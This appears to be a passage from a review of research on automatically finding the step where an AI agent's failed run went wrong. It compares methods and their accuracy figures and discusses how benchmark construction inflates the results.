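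These proportions describe bugs that developers reported and fixed, which may differ from the causes of harmful incidents. For example, an over-broad token that works as designed might never appear in a bug report. Shah and colleagues also filtered out problems that nobody could reproduce, and failures that depend on chance are especially likely to be among them. Most of the 145 developers they surveyed said the list covered the faults they had met. But one said that many of the failures they saw were outputs that looked correct but were logically wrong, which the list does not clearly separate from format errors.

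### Finding the decisive step automatically

A person needs over 20 minutes to find where a typical failed run went wrong. For *AGENTRX* (2026), Barke, Goyal and colleagues spent 62.5 hours labelling 170 such runs. In each run they marked the first failure from which the agent did not recover, then they built a program to find it. The program derives checks from the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run itself. For instance, if an agent reports 11 available T-shirt options, the program recounts them in the tool's output. A language model then reads the list of failed checks and judges which step contains the unrecovered failure.

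*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) traces how information passes from step to step. In one example, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved the right table at step 12, left out one film at step 16 and gave the wrong total at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) turns the run into a graph and checks it for ten kinds of failure, such as repeating a step or stopping too early.

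| Method | Failed runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues | 44 web and file tasks | 36% |
| | 39 retail service tasks | 43% |
| | 45 mixed tasks from earlier collections | 62% |
| | 42 cloud-service incidents | 82% |
| Deng and colleagues | 184 from the Who&When collection | 49–53% |
| | 300 from Who&When Pro | 76–80% |
| Bi and colleagues | 184 from Who&When | 22–38% |

The highest figures come from easier tests. The cloud-service runs had a median of only three steps, so even a random guess would often be right. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built Who&When Pro by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run if it then failed. This makes the true cause clear, but the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in the runs of one agent, picking the last step that contained any reasoning located the error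 99.7 per cent of the time. In tests by Deng and colleagues, a model asked to read the whole run and name the step found 68 to 72 per cent of the errors in Who&When Pro, but only 15 to 18 per cent in Who&When, where the errors arose naturally.

Some published figures also count near misses. Bi and colleagues report accuracy of up to 78 per cent, but they accept answers up to three steps off in either direction, a range that can cover most of a short run. Part of the remaining disagreement is about which mistake to look for. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, which the agent may recover from, while Bi and colleagues' method picks the one that best explains the bad outcome.

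Automatic methods can also mistake a consequence for the cause. In one run, an agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. Barke and colleagues' program identified the cause as a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. To check such a diagnosis, an investigator can correct the suspected step and replay the run from there several times. If the agent still fails as often as before, the real cause is probably elsewhere.

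Even imperfect diagnoses can be useful. When Deng and colleagues fed theirs into a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual method.

The agent may not be at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and found that 12 had failed for reasons other than the agent's behaviour. A method that must always select a faulty step would wrongly attribute those failures to the agent. It would also miss a cause that came before the run, such as the creation of the PocketOS token, unless someone added that event to the record.
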